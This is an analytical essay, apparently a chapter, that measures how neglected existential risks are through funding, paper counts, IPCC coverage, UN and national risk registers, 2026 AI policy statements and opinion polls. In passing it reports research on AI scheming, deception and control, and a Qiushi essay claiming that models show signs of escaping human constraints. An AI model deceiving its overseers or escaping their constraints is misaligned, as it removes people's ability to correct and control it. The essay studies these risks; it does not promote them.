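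When judging neglect, it makes sense to report targeted and incidental spending separately. The targeted total is fairly reliable for AI but much less so for biological and nuclear risk, where governments provide most of the money and rarely separate spending on the worst cases from the rest. Comparisons of neglect between these fields are therefore safest when they cover only private funding. Nuclear risk now receives the least private funding of the three.

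### Is ice cream still ahead?

Whether Ord's comparison with ice cream is true depends on the same choice. He used an estimate of $60 billion for the global ice cream market in 2018, about 600 times his figure for spending aimed at existential risk. By 2026, targeted grants for AI safety and biosecurity had reached about $2 billion, so the ratio would be about 30 to 1 even if ice cream sales had not grown. If Berger's $40 billion a year arrived and donors spent all of it on existential risk, that spending would still be less than ice cream sales.

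Ord's comparison holds for targeted spending, as he intended, but not under a wider definition. He sets climate change aside, and mentions an estimate of around $400 billion a year for climate spending, most of which goes to renewable energy and does little about the extreme warming that might threaten civilisation. Including even a sixth of that money would put the total above $60 billion, and so would counting nuclear deterrence. The comparison is also too crude to show change. It remained true every year from 2020 to 2026, while targeted spending rose twentyfold.

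## What do counts of research papers show?

People still cite a chart in Bostrom's 2013 paper as evidence of neglect. In August 2012 he searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for papers on human extinction, dung beetles, snowboarding and a few other topics. The chart shows about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Bostrom thought it striking that academics gave existential risk so little attention compared with less important subjects.

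Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, two humanities scholars critical of Bostrom, repeated the search in March 2020 and reported the results in *Endgame Philosophy* (2021). They found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction. Both counts had more than doubled in under eight years, and the ratio was still about 20 to 1.

The chart is fair evidence about academic careers. In 2012 very few people had jobs that let them study human extinction as such, and journals published little about it. Bostrom suggests reasons for this, including that the subject crosses many disciplines and that the biggest risks don't suit standard research methods. Human extinction can't be studied through trials or through the kind of fieldwork that a doctoral student can publish within a year or two, such as counting beetles.

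The chart is a much weaker measure of how hard people are working to prevent extinction. It leaves out most of the work of government laboratories, intelligence agencies and companies, and it counts a careless paper the same as an excellent one. It also leaves out research on nuclear war, pandemics or asteroids that doesn't mention human extinction. Bostrom concedes in a note that a large academic literature bears on individual existential risks.

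Schuster and Woods object to the search terms for a different reason. They think Bostrom's definition of existential risk wrongly excludes the destruction of whole peoples, and they found 7,166 papers on genocide in Scopus. Research on why states commit genocide could help explain how someone might try to kill far more people. But most papers on genocide are not about whether humanity as a whole could survive a threat, so adding all 7,166 would make the count too high.

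They also searched JSTOR, a database that mainly covers the humanities and social sciences, and got 66,809 results for "human extinction". That is half as many as for "extinction" alone, which is hard to believe if every article contains the exact phrase, so the search probably included any article with both words somewhere in its text. "Existential risk" gave a little over 100 results.

### How the search term changes the ratio

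In February 2019, a Google Scholar search for dung beetles gave 1,830 results for the period since 2018. The table compares this figure with four counts of research on existential risk, each made in a different way. The comparison shifts easily depending on which count is used.

| Search | Results | Dung beetle results for each risk result |
|---|---|---|
| "Human extinction" | 449 | 4.1 |
| Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" | 940 | 1.9 |
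| Adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts | 1,180 | 1.6 |
| The same, without entries that Google knows only from citations | about 1,180 | 0.9 |

In the last row, dung beetles have the lower total because removing citation-only entries cuts it to 1,080 and hardly changes the other total. The ratio has dropped from about four to slightly less than one, although the amount of research is the same in every row.

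The last row is also the least reliable. The beetle papers sampled were about beetles, but many of the risk papers had nothing to do with risks to humanity, and some were unrelated physics papers. Other changes to the search also bring in irrelevant papers. Searching for "catastrophic risk" without the word "global" adds papers about insurance against hurricanes and droughts, and searching for "mass extinction" adds papers about dinosaurs.

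The ratio also depends on the database. It is 21 to 1 in Scopus and 4 to 1 in Google Scholar. Much of this difference is probably because Scopus normally searches titles, abstracts and keywords, while Google Scholar also searches full texts and so finds papers that mention human extinction only in passing.

### The literature that uses the name

Jehn and colleagues made a more careful count. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in titles, abstracts and any full texts it held. They found 3,437 documents.

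They then grouped the documents by shared references, because documents that cite the same works are usually about related subjects. The more documents cite a reference, the less it counts. For example, if 200 documents cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, it adds 1/200 to the link between any two of them, while a study that only two documents cite adds 1/2 to the link between them.

About half of the documents shared too few references with the rest to fit into a group, so the team looked through them by hand. It also removed off-topic groups. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: foundations of the field, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology. Transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome human limits, appears partly because several early writers on existential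 risk, including Bostrom, were also transhumanists.

The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Output dipped in 2020, when only the pandemics cluster grew. Jehn and colleagues suspect that researchers put other work aside to study COVID-19. In most years, AI accounts for about a quarter of the documents and climate change for slightly less.

The number of papers has grown, but a few retirements or lost grants could visibly reduce it, because much of the work depends on a few people and organisations. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60 per cent of the publications, and a handful of people write most of the papers on foundations and on food security. Many of the most prolific authors worked at four small organisations, one of which, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has since closed.

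Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although it is one of the oldest and most obvious global dangers. Scholars have studied it since 1945, long before anyone used the term "global catastrophic risk", but they mostly cite one another. Research on asteroids and ecosystem collapse is also largely missing. In United Nations documents, by contrast, most mentions of existential hazards are about nuclear war.

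### Papers wrongly included, and papers left out

The total of 3,437 is too high in one respect, because "existential risk" is also an ordinary phrase. Doctors use it for a threat to a patient's life, and business writers for a threat to an industry. Most papers in the pandemics cluster use it loosely for something very bad. The yearly totals still include some of these false positives, as well as papers that mention the subject only once. But a separate collection, hand-checked by researchers, shows a similar upward trend, so the growth is not just a change in how people use the phrase. Jehn and colleagues recommend "global catastrophic risk" as a search term because hardly anyone uses it to mean anything else.

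The count also leaves out much relevant work. Jehn's own team wrote a study of how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, but the search missed it because the paper uses neither search term. The search also missed the modelling study behind the estimate of five billion deaths from a nuclear war. The count omits much of the economics of catastrophic climate change, as well as research on simultaneous harvest failures and studies of how past societies collapsed. Technical work on AI safety often appears on specialist web forums, which academic catalogues don't cover.

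The relevant papers this count misses probably far outnumber the irrelevant ones it includes, so 150 papers a year is a poor estimate of all useful research. It is a better estimate of how many papers treat global catastrophe as a subject in its own right. Such papers have their own value because specialists in one hazard rarely ask how several disasters might interact or which deserves the most money. A shortage of them could therefore matter even if every hazard had plenty of researchers.

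### Comparing attention with probability

Raw counts don't show how many papers there should be. A more demanding test compares how much attention researchers give each outcome with how likely it is. Climate change suits this test because scientists can express its outcomes on a single scale, in degrees of warming, and estimate the probability of each.

*Betting on the best case* (2021), by Jehn and several co-authors, counted how often reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, mentioned each level of warming. It then compared the counts with estimates of how likely each level was. The reports mentioned warming of 1.5°C and 2°C far more often than the probabilities would suggest, and warming of 3°C or more far less often.

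A follow-up by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues (2022), *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, found that the first four assessment reports gave roughly equal attention to temperatures above and below 2°C. The fifth and sixth reports concentrated on lower temperatures, and in the sixth only 14 per cent of the mentions were above 2°C. The University of Giessen's announcement of the paper (2022) cites a forecast by the International Energy Agency that existing measures would lead to at least 2.4°C of warming, and possibly 2.8°C, so most of the sixth report's mentions were of temperatures below the forecast range.

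Politics is probably part of the explanation. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C, so they wanted to know what those levels would mean. The agreement can't explain the fifth report, which came out in 2013 and 2014, but governments had already adopted the 2°C target by then. The IPCC also assesses published studies rather than doing its own research, so its reports reflect what scientists have written as well as what governments ask about.

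Counting mentions of temperatures may miss some research on high warming. Many studies of climate impacts use a scenario called RCP8.5, in which emissions stay very high and the world warms by about 4.3°C. A report can discuss such a study at length and name only the scenario, not the temperature. Critics of the 2022 paper argue that research on climate impacts is, if anything, too pessimistic, because it relies so heavily on this scenario. That could be true even if mentions of high temperatures have become rarer, since specialists in floods or crops may still use an extreme scenario for their calculations. A fairer count would convert each scenario into its expected temperature and include it.

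The probabilities are also changing. *When Less Warming Means More Fear*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says that warming of 4 to 6°C by 2100 looks less likely each year. If so, some shift in research away from those temperatures makes sense. But it would not justify concentrating on warming below 2°C while expected warming was nearer 2.5°C.

However, probability alone is the wrong standard for judging how much attention a catastrophe should get, because unlikely outcomes can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose, for illustration, that warming of 2 to 3°C has a 60 per cent chance and would do one unit of damage, while warming above 4°C has a 5 per cent chance and would do 20 units. The expected losses are 0.6 and 1. Researchers who divided their attention in proportion to probability would give the milder outcome 12 times as much, although the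 extreme one has the larger expected loss. Judged by expected loss, the neglect of high warming could be worse than the comparison with probability suggests.

By the same test, AI gets less than its share of the general literature on catastrophic risk, although Jehn and colleagues think it dominates that literature and would like to see more work on other hazards. AI accounts for only about a quarter of the documents, while Ord attributes about 60 per cent of existential risk to it, and the superforecasters' median estimates imply nearly 40 per cent of extinction risk. The calculation leaves out most technical research on AI safety, though, and most research on nuclear war.

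### The share of AI research that concerns safety

Researchers can also measure safety papers as a share of all AI papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026) examined 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva mainly wanted to show that AI safety research ignores harm to Black people, but the data also show the field's size in detail.

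A language model read every title and abstract and sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. It put doubtful cases under safety or ethics. A second model with more detailed instructions then read the safety papers and removed those in which safety was only a side issue, reducing their number from 3,172 to 2,182.

The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 (34 papers) to 1.5 per cent in 2023, 4 per cent in 2024 and 6.4 per cent in 2025 (1,282 papers). It is probably still rising. In a similar classification, 8.3 per cent of the papers accepted in 2026 by ICLR and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, were on safety.

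Silva checked the labels with a model from a different developer. The two sets of labels matched for 98 per cent of papers in the first round and 85 per cent in the second, after adjusting for how the sample was drawn. A human reviewer looked at 131 disagreements and sided with the original label in 96 of them. The number for any one year could be somewhat wrong, but errors of this size cannot explain a thirteenfold rise.

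The definition of safety makes a bigger difference. Silva counts work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable AI, including protection against misuse and loss of control, but excludes general work on reliability. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched titles and abstracts at many of the same conferences for keywords, using a definition of safety that also covers discrimination, offensive content and factual errors. They put safety at about 12 per cent of papers in 2025, nearly twice Silva's figure.

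Chalkidis and Søgaard's broader definition also makes the growth look much slower. They found that safety's share was already about 9 per cent in 2022, so it grew by only a third in three years. Silva's data imply a share of at most 1.5 per cent in 2022, and so at least a fourfold increase. Research on biased or inaccurate chatbots was well established by 2022, whereas research on the dangers of very capable systems mostly came later. The narrower definition is therefore better for judging whether academics responded to warnings about catastrophic AI.

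Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2025) uses another broad definition, which includes robustness and explainability. It found almost as many papers purely about safety (2,874) as purely about ethics (2,959). In Silva's data, ethics papers outnumber safety papers by nearly two to one over the whole period, although safety moved slightly ahead in 2025.

Leading conferences may not be typical of AI research in general. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers a far larger collection of articles and finds that safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research between 2018 and 2023, or some 45,000 articles. There is no accepted definition of AI safety research, so ETO wrote a very broad one of its own. It used a trained classifier to find the articles and left out those published only in Chinese.

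Most of the gap between ETO's 2 per cent and Silva's 6.4 per cent comes from the dates. Silva's data for 2020 to 2023 contain 320 safety papers out of 34,617, or 0.9 per cent. Silva's narrow definition therefore gave less than half of ETO's share for those years, even at the leading conferences. ETO's data end just before the sharpest growth, so they don't measure how much attention safety gets now.

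Safety's share of papers is also much larger than its share of money, since safety grants in 2025 came to about 0.3 per cent of the investment in AI startups. This is partly because a safety paper can cost very little, while most AI investment pays for computing, products and staff that never lead to a conference paper.

The share of papers about safety can rise while few of them study the most dangerous possibilities. In Silva's data, three topics account for 72 per cent of safety papers: interpretability, which studies the inner workings of models; red-teaming, which looks for ways to make models misbehave; and training models to follow human intentions. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are mainly about scheming and deception, controlling untrustworthy AI, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

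Bostrom warned in 2013 that new money for existential risk research might go to minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods. The 28 papers are consistent with that worry but are weak evidence for it. Each paper could be assigned only one main topic, so a study that tried to extract bioweapons advice from a chatbot might count as red-teaming. Companies and government institutes often publish tests for dangerous capabilities in their own reports, which Silva's data do not cover. Interpretability could also be one of the best ways to detect a deceptive model, even if papers on it never mention deception.

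## Do governments and international bodies treat these risks as a priority?

Officials talk about existential risk more than they did twenty years ago, but few laws or budgets deal with it as a category. Governments mostly handle the dangers one at a time, through arms control treaties, health agencies and disaster plans. They designed many of these arrangements for events much smaller than a global catastrophe.

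### Mentions at the United Nations

In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) examined how documents in the UN Digital Library discuss threats to civilisation and human survival. They found 97 mentions of existential risks, of which 67 were about nuclear war and only 30 were about all other dangers or existential risk as a category. Boyd and Wilson infer that the UN gives too little attention to threats such as AI, synthetic biology and supervolcanoes.

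Like a search for papers on "human extinction", the count misses work on individual dangers that doesn't use the general label. It also counts a passing remark the same as a resolution. The archive goes back decades, so part of nuclear war's lead probably dates from the Cold War.

The number of mentions is also a poor guide to action. Boyd and Wilson want the UN to treat the neglected risks as it already treats nuclear war and asteroids. Asteroids account for at most 30 of the 97 mentions, yet a UN-backed network of observatories shares warnings about them, and astronomers have found nearly all the largest ones. Nuclear war gets most of the mentions, yet nuclear-armed countries still spend around $100 billion a year on these weapons. Boyd and Wilson recognise the problem, and *Existential Risk*, a short commentary by two risk analysts, quotes their advice to "move beyond the statistics of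 rhetoric" and look at what governments are doing.

### What the UN has done since

In September 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the organisation's future. He wrote that some global risks were now existential and called for better efforts to define and identify them. Moorhouse and Balwit (2021), in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, list his proposals, including a regular Global Risk Report, an Emergency Platform for extreme crises, a Futures Lab and a Special Envoy for future generations. They note that these were only proposals to the member states.

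In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future, together with a declaration on future generations. The pact acknowledges "rising catastrophic and existential risks", including nuclear war. But it is not legally binding, and Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, find that it lacks developed mechanisms for acting on these risks. The phrase had appeared three years earlier in a report by the Secretary-General. Its inclusion in a text that governments negotiated among themselves is some progress, because any of them could have objected.

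The UN's disaster-risk office, UNDRR, also worked on Guterres's request. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) started with a catalogue of 302 hazards that the office had drawn up with the International Science Council. They used a literature review, 254 responses to a survey of specialists and two online discussions to identify ten hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe. The ten do not include asteroids, but they do include pandemics, nuclear winter, volcanic gases, international armed conflict and harmful algal blooms. The researchers treat climate change and AI separately, as processes that could create or worsen many other hazards. They conclude that current systems for managing risk are not fit for worst-case scenarios.

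UNDRR presents this work as a response to growing international demand, but much of the initiative came from outside the UN. Only one of the seven authors worked for UNDRR. Four worked for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance or Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both of which try to get governments to take such risks more seriously, and the Simon Institute paid for the literature review and the survey. In a foresight paper, the Government of Canada (2023) expected existential risk to be on the agenda of the UN's 2024 summit because the field had famous founders, support from technology billionaires and prominent research centres. It also reported growing scepticism about the idea and about its supporters' motives. Outside experts help to write many UN papers, which is not improper, but it means that a few determined people can get existential risk mentioned in official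 documents without any government changing its priorities.

The hazard catalogue is a better test, because planners use it. UNDRR's *UN releases updated guide to 282 global hazards* announces a new edition covering dangers from wildfires to cyberattacks. According to Boyd and Wilson, it includes asteroid impacts, large eruptions and armed conflict, but not nuclear war. The UN's main list for disaster planners therefore omits the danger behind most UN mentions of existential risk. One likely reason is that other parts of the UN deal with nuclear weapons. The General Assembly recently created an Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, which has invited evidence from outside researchers, including the essay *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*. Britain, France and Russia opposed the panel, which suggests that they expected it to have some effect.

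### What officials told interviewers

Documents don't show what their writers believe. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020 who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in the British government, the US Congress, the UN, the European Commission, campaign groups or companies. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments could cope and the obstacles to doing so.

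The interviewees widely doubted that existing policies were adequate. Early in 2020, a UN specialist in health security said that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Several expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019, a senior government adviser feared that the world would not take pandemics seriously until one happened, as the United States had changed its view of terrorism only after the attacks of September 2001.

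They disagreed about whether catastrophic risk was a useful category. One said the term scared senior leaders, and preferred "tail end risk mitigation". Another hoped that within a few years they could mention it to a general without sounding like a "doomsday prepper". An AI policymaker found it hard to have a meaningful conversation in such general terms, and people working on specific problems tended to turn quickly from distant threats to problems they could fix soon. Searches for "existential risk" in official documents may therefore miss officials who take the worst cases seriously but avoid the phrase because it puts their colleagues off.

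Money and time were common obstacles. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat emergencies as unpredictable exceptions. When a health ministry requests money for "preparedness", treasury officials ask what return they will get, and the ministry has no standard definition of the term to help it answer. UN staff respond to the instructions of member states, the news and competition from other agencies. One interviewee compared legislators to "single parents with three jobs", who can think only about the next thing.

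Other obstacles come from rivalry between countries. A country that makes a scarce medical product will serve its own citizens first, whatever it has promised. If one country regulates a technology strictly, companies may move to another. Nathan and Hyams distinguish these conflicts of interest from cases where a risk drops off the agenda almost by accident. A persistent official or better wording can sometimes put such a risk back on the agenda, but neither will remove the pressure of elections or military competition.

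One interviewee said heSpersuaded a congressional aide that some catastrophic risks deserved more attention and helped the aide change a few words in a directive. As a result, a significant amount of money went to research on the ethics of the issue. The legislator the aide worked for, he said, "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues". So even spending can reflect one aide's interest rather than the legislature's priorities.

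The interviews show a range of views, but 16 people are too few to show how common each view is. Nathan and Hyams recruited trusted contacts and people those contacts referred, and those who agree to discuss the dangers of new technology have probably thought about them more than most of their colleagues. The interviewees put more hope in scientists, companies and campaign groups than in reforming their own institutions. None of them raised commissions for future generations unprompted, though the idea is popular among academics.

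### National risk registers

Many governments keep a risk register, which lists possible emergencies and estimates how likely and how damaging each is. Britain publishes a version of its register. New Zealand's was secret in 2021 and reportedly contained 42 risks. Boyd and Wilson (2021) complained about this secrecy in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*.

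The number of risks in a government's public register is a misleading indicator of its concern. The British register grew from 38 risks in 2020 to 89 in 2023, according to *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* by CLTR, a British think tank on extreme risks. This was mainly a change in what the government told the public, because a confidential assessment had already covered many of the new entries.

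Few national risk registers cover the worst dangers. In 2021 Britain's register mentioned nuclear attack but not nuclear winter, and referred to AI once in passing. Boyd and Wilson later examined assessments from five countries, drew on Kohler's study of nine, and concluded that these assessments included few global catastrophic risks, if any.

One reason is the time horizon. *High impact low probability events*, a 2026 research review, finds that public registers often look only five years ahead, a period in which almost any global catastrophe is unlikely. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 9 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.6 per cent over five years. If such a catastrophe killed a tenth of Britain's population, nearly seven million people would die, so the expected loss over five years is about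 40,000 deaths. A flood with a one in four chance of killing 1,000 people has an expected loss of 250. Even if the catastrophe forecast were 100 times too high, its expected loss would still be larger than the flood's.

Risk registers often hide differences in scale by placing each risk on a coloured grid, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. If the highest impact band starts at 1,000 deaths, a disaster that kills 2,000 people gets the same impact score as one that kills seven million, and it ranks higher overall if it is more likely. Boyd and Wilson give examples in which the risks with the largest expected harm rank level with common minor events.

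British planners also work with a "reasonable worst case" for each hazard, a severe but plausible version that leaves out possibilities they consider too remote. This is sensible for deciding how many ambulances a city needs, but it works badly for catastrophic risks, where the remote possibilities may matter most.

The British government wants its register to support planning for consequences that different emergencies share, so the register can be useful without listing every cause. A plan for a long power cut, for example, can help after a storm or a cyberattack. But plans for ordinary disasters usually assume that help and supplies will arrive from elsewhere. Boyd and Wilson argue in their 2025 article that a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere would harm New Zealand mainly by cutting off trade, including fuel for farm machinery, while a nuclear winter reduced harvests. An earthquake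 plan that relies on imported fuel would not help in that case. New Zealand's government left war out of a draft briefing on long-term resilience that it published in August 2025.

Public registers probably understate what governments have considered in private, especially about war. *Climate change, pandemics, biodiversity loss*, an opinion article on the University of Cambridge's website, criticises governments for failing to imagine the worst but partly exempts defence ministries. Boyd and Wilson are advocates as well as researchers, and Boyd runs a charity that campaigns on catastrophic risk, but their claims about omissions from published registers are easy to check.

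### The American act and RAND's assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is one of the few laws that deal with these risks as a category. It requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment covering the next 30 years, six times as long as a typical risk register covers. The two agencies asked a research centre run by RAND, an American policy institute, to carry it out. RAND (2024) assessed AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, and rapid and severe climate change. It concluded that global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

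RAND's list closely follows the examples in the act. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, point out that the reasons for choosing those examples are unclear. The act mentions emerging technologies in general, for instance, but AI is the only one RAND assessed separately. Engineered viruses can be counted under pandemics, but other new technologies have no obvious place on the list.

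RAND published its assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the act's deadline for a report to Congress. The next one is not due until the 2030s. AI has changed greatly since 2024, so officials who rely on the first assessment will soon be using outdated information about the technology.

The act also requires the government to add to federal emergency plans a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, and then to test it in an exercise. These steps are harder than commissioning a study, because agencies have to decide who would supply food, water and power, and an exercise can expose their mistakes. Boyd and Wilson recommend the act as a model for New Zealand. They cite the law and RAND's assessment as evidence of US action, but no finished strategy or exercise.

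### AI in the autumn of 2026

Official statements about AI risk can change within weeks, as the American president's did in 2026. On 14 September, Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October, he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

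Policy changed much less than these remarks did, so counting the remarks could overstate how much of a presidential priority AI risk had become. The task force is a new office, but public reports from those weeks describe no new binding federal limits on AI developers and no dedicated budget for reducing catastrophic risk.

The "hoax" remark was an equally poor guide to what the government was doing. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The investigation had begun in the summer, before Trump made the remark. It relied on the agency's existing powers, so it did not require anyone in the White House to believe that AI could cause human extinction.

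In November *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. An essay there probably means more than an offhand remark by a president, because Chinese officials read the journal for guidance on the party's thinking. But Chinese leaders could also use the warning to justify tighter control of technology companies or a larger role in writing international rules, whatever they believe about extinction.

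China's economic planning agency took a more concrete step on 3 November, when it promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. This was only a promise, and a law on AI safety could be mainly about censorship or data protection.

A few weeks is too short to expect a new law, so the lack of one in November does not prove that the warnings were empty. Warnings have sometimes come shortly before binding rules. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted a statement on the risk of extinction from AI in a major speech. Three months later, negotiators agreed on the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of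 worldwide turnover. Her speech may have helped, but the Commission had proposed the act in 2021, mostly to deal with other problems.

### Which signs are hardest to fake?

A government can appear to care about a risk when it doesn't. The table ranks five official indicators by how hard they are to fake, starting with the easiest.

| Indicator | What it costs a government | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
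| Mentions | Almost nothing | A leader can say the opposite a month later |
| Strategies and assessments | Staff time, and embarrassment if nothing follows | Nobody has to carry them out |
| Offices | Salaries, and a possible critic inside government | The office may have no power |
| Budgets | Money that other programmes wanted | Most of it may serve ordinary purposes |
| Binding rules | Freedom of action, and a fight with those the rules restrict | Nobody may check compliance |

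Offices are weaker evidence than budgets that a government treats a risk as a priority, because it can create an office with a few staff and close it quietly. Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one five-year term. Binding rules are the strongest evidence because they usually outlast the government that made them, whereas a legislature can cut a budget the following year.

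That advantage depends on enforcement. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention has no inspectors, so breaking the promise carried little risk. The ban on chemical weapons, which does have inspectors, is much harder to evade.

The International Health Regulations, which commit countries to prepare for epidemics and report dangerous outbreaks, are also legally binding. Sundaram and Mani cite a review which found that many countries only partly followed them, did not know them well enough or deliberately ignored them. A binding rule that nobody enforces should rank lower, close to a strategy.

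A government that makes sacrifices to reduce a risk, such as accepting inspections or moving money from popular programmes, probably means what it says about that risk. The absence of such sacrifices is weaker evidence that a government doesn't care, because it may have found no measure that justified them or failed to win enough votes for one.

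## Does the public take these risks seriously?

Most people tell pollsters that human extinction would be bad and that governments should prepare for catastrophes. In recent American polls, most also say that AI could threaten humanity. But few name any of these dangers among their most important issues, and pollsters seldom ask what people would give up to reduce them.

A survey can measure whether people agree that a risk exists, whether it worries them, how high they rank it, or what they would give up to reduce it. One person's answers to these questions can differ widely. A farmer may agree that a huge volcanic eruption could ruin the world's harvests but never worry about it. Her neighbour may worry a great deal and still vote based on hospital waiting times, or oppose a tax to fund emergency grain stores.

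### Support for government planning

The most direct evidence of public attitudes to catastrophic risks in general comes from New Zealand. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports a July 2024 survey of 1,012 adults, weighted to match the population by age, gender, education and ethnicity. Sixty-six per cent wanted the government to develop specific plans for extreme risks such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and 60 per cent supported a dedicated commission or agency to monitor and report on these risks. Depending on the proposal, 8 to 15 per cent were opposed, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure.

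The margin of error is about four points, so both majorities are too large to be explained by sampling error. Support for planning rose with age, education, income and trust in scientists, but it hardly differed between the political left and right, men and women, or ethnic groups.

However, the survey did not ask how people would weigh such plans against other priorities, such as schools or hospitals. Kerr and colleagues propose using citizens' assemblies and focus groups to find out. They also suggest that some people may have been neutral or opposed for reasons such as fatalism, distrust of government or more immediate worries, but they have no data on which of these matters most.

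Recent events can also affect the answers. In early 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,000 New Zealanders for the government about national hazards. Its *2026 National Risks Public Survey* (2026) warns that news reports during the fieldwork, particularly about a storm in mid-February, may have influenced responses.

Few surveys put the same questions about several catastrophic risks to people in many countries. CleanTechnica's *Global Attitudes To Climate Change Risks Show Increasing Concern* (2017) reports one by the pollster ComRes, which interviewed more than 8,000 people in Australia, Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. A majority were concerned about catastrophic climate change. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates COVID-19, the full-scale war in Ukraine and ChatGPT.

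A newer comparison, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, draws on surveys of 185 Americans in 2022 and 143 Chinese people in 2023. About 69 per cent of the Americans and 70 per cent of the Chinese said that extinction within a century would be bad, while 7 per cent of the Americans and 9 per cent of the Chinese said it would be good. The rest said neither. The median estimate of its probability was 5 per cent in the American sample and 15 per cent in the Chinese one, but with samples this small the difference could be due to chance.

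### American polls on AI in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and the story spread widely. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

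Soon afterwards, the American pollster David Shor reported, in posts quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that 64 per cent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet he also reported that AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, about level with crime.

The two figures are compatible, partly because the first question asks only whether AI is likely to be something that *could* pose a threat. A voter who thinks the chance of disaster is 2 per cent can reasonably say yes.

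Other polls from the same weeks show how much the results depend on the wording. The research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent said it almost certainly would, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Politico added these together and reported that 63 per cent of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* repeats that summary. Without the people who chose "moderate", the figure would have been 37 per cent.

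Asking people whether they are concerned gives a higher number. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but only 38 per cent were *very* concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

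Worry about AI is also becoming partisan in the United States. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. But in the Politico poll, 17 per cent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, so the parties may differ less about the most extreme outcome than about AI in general.

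### What the resignation changed

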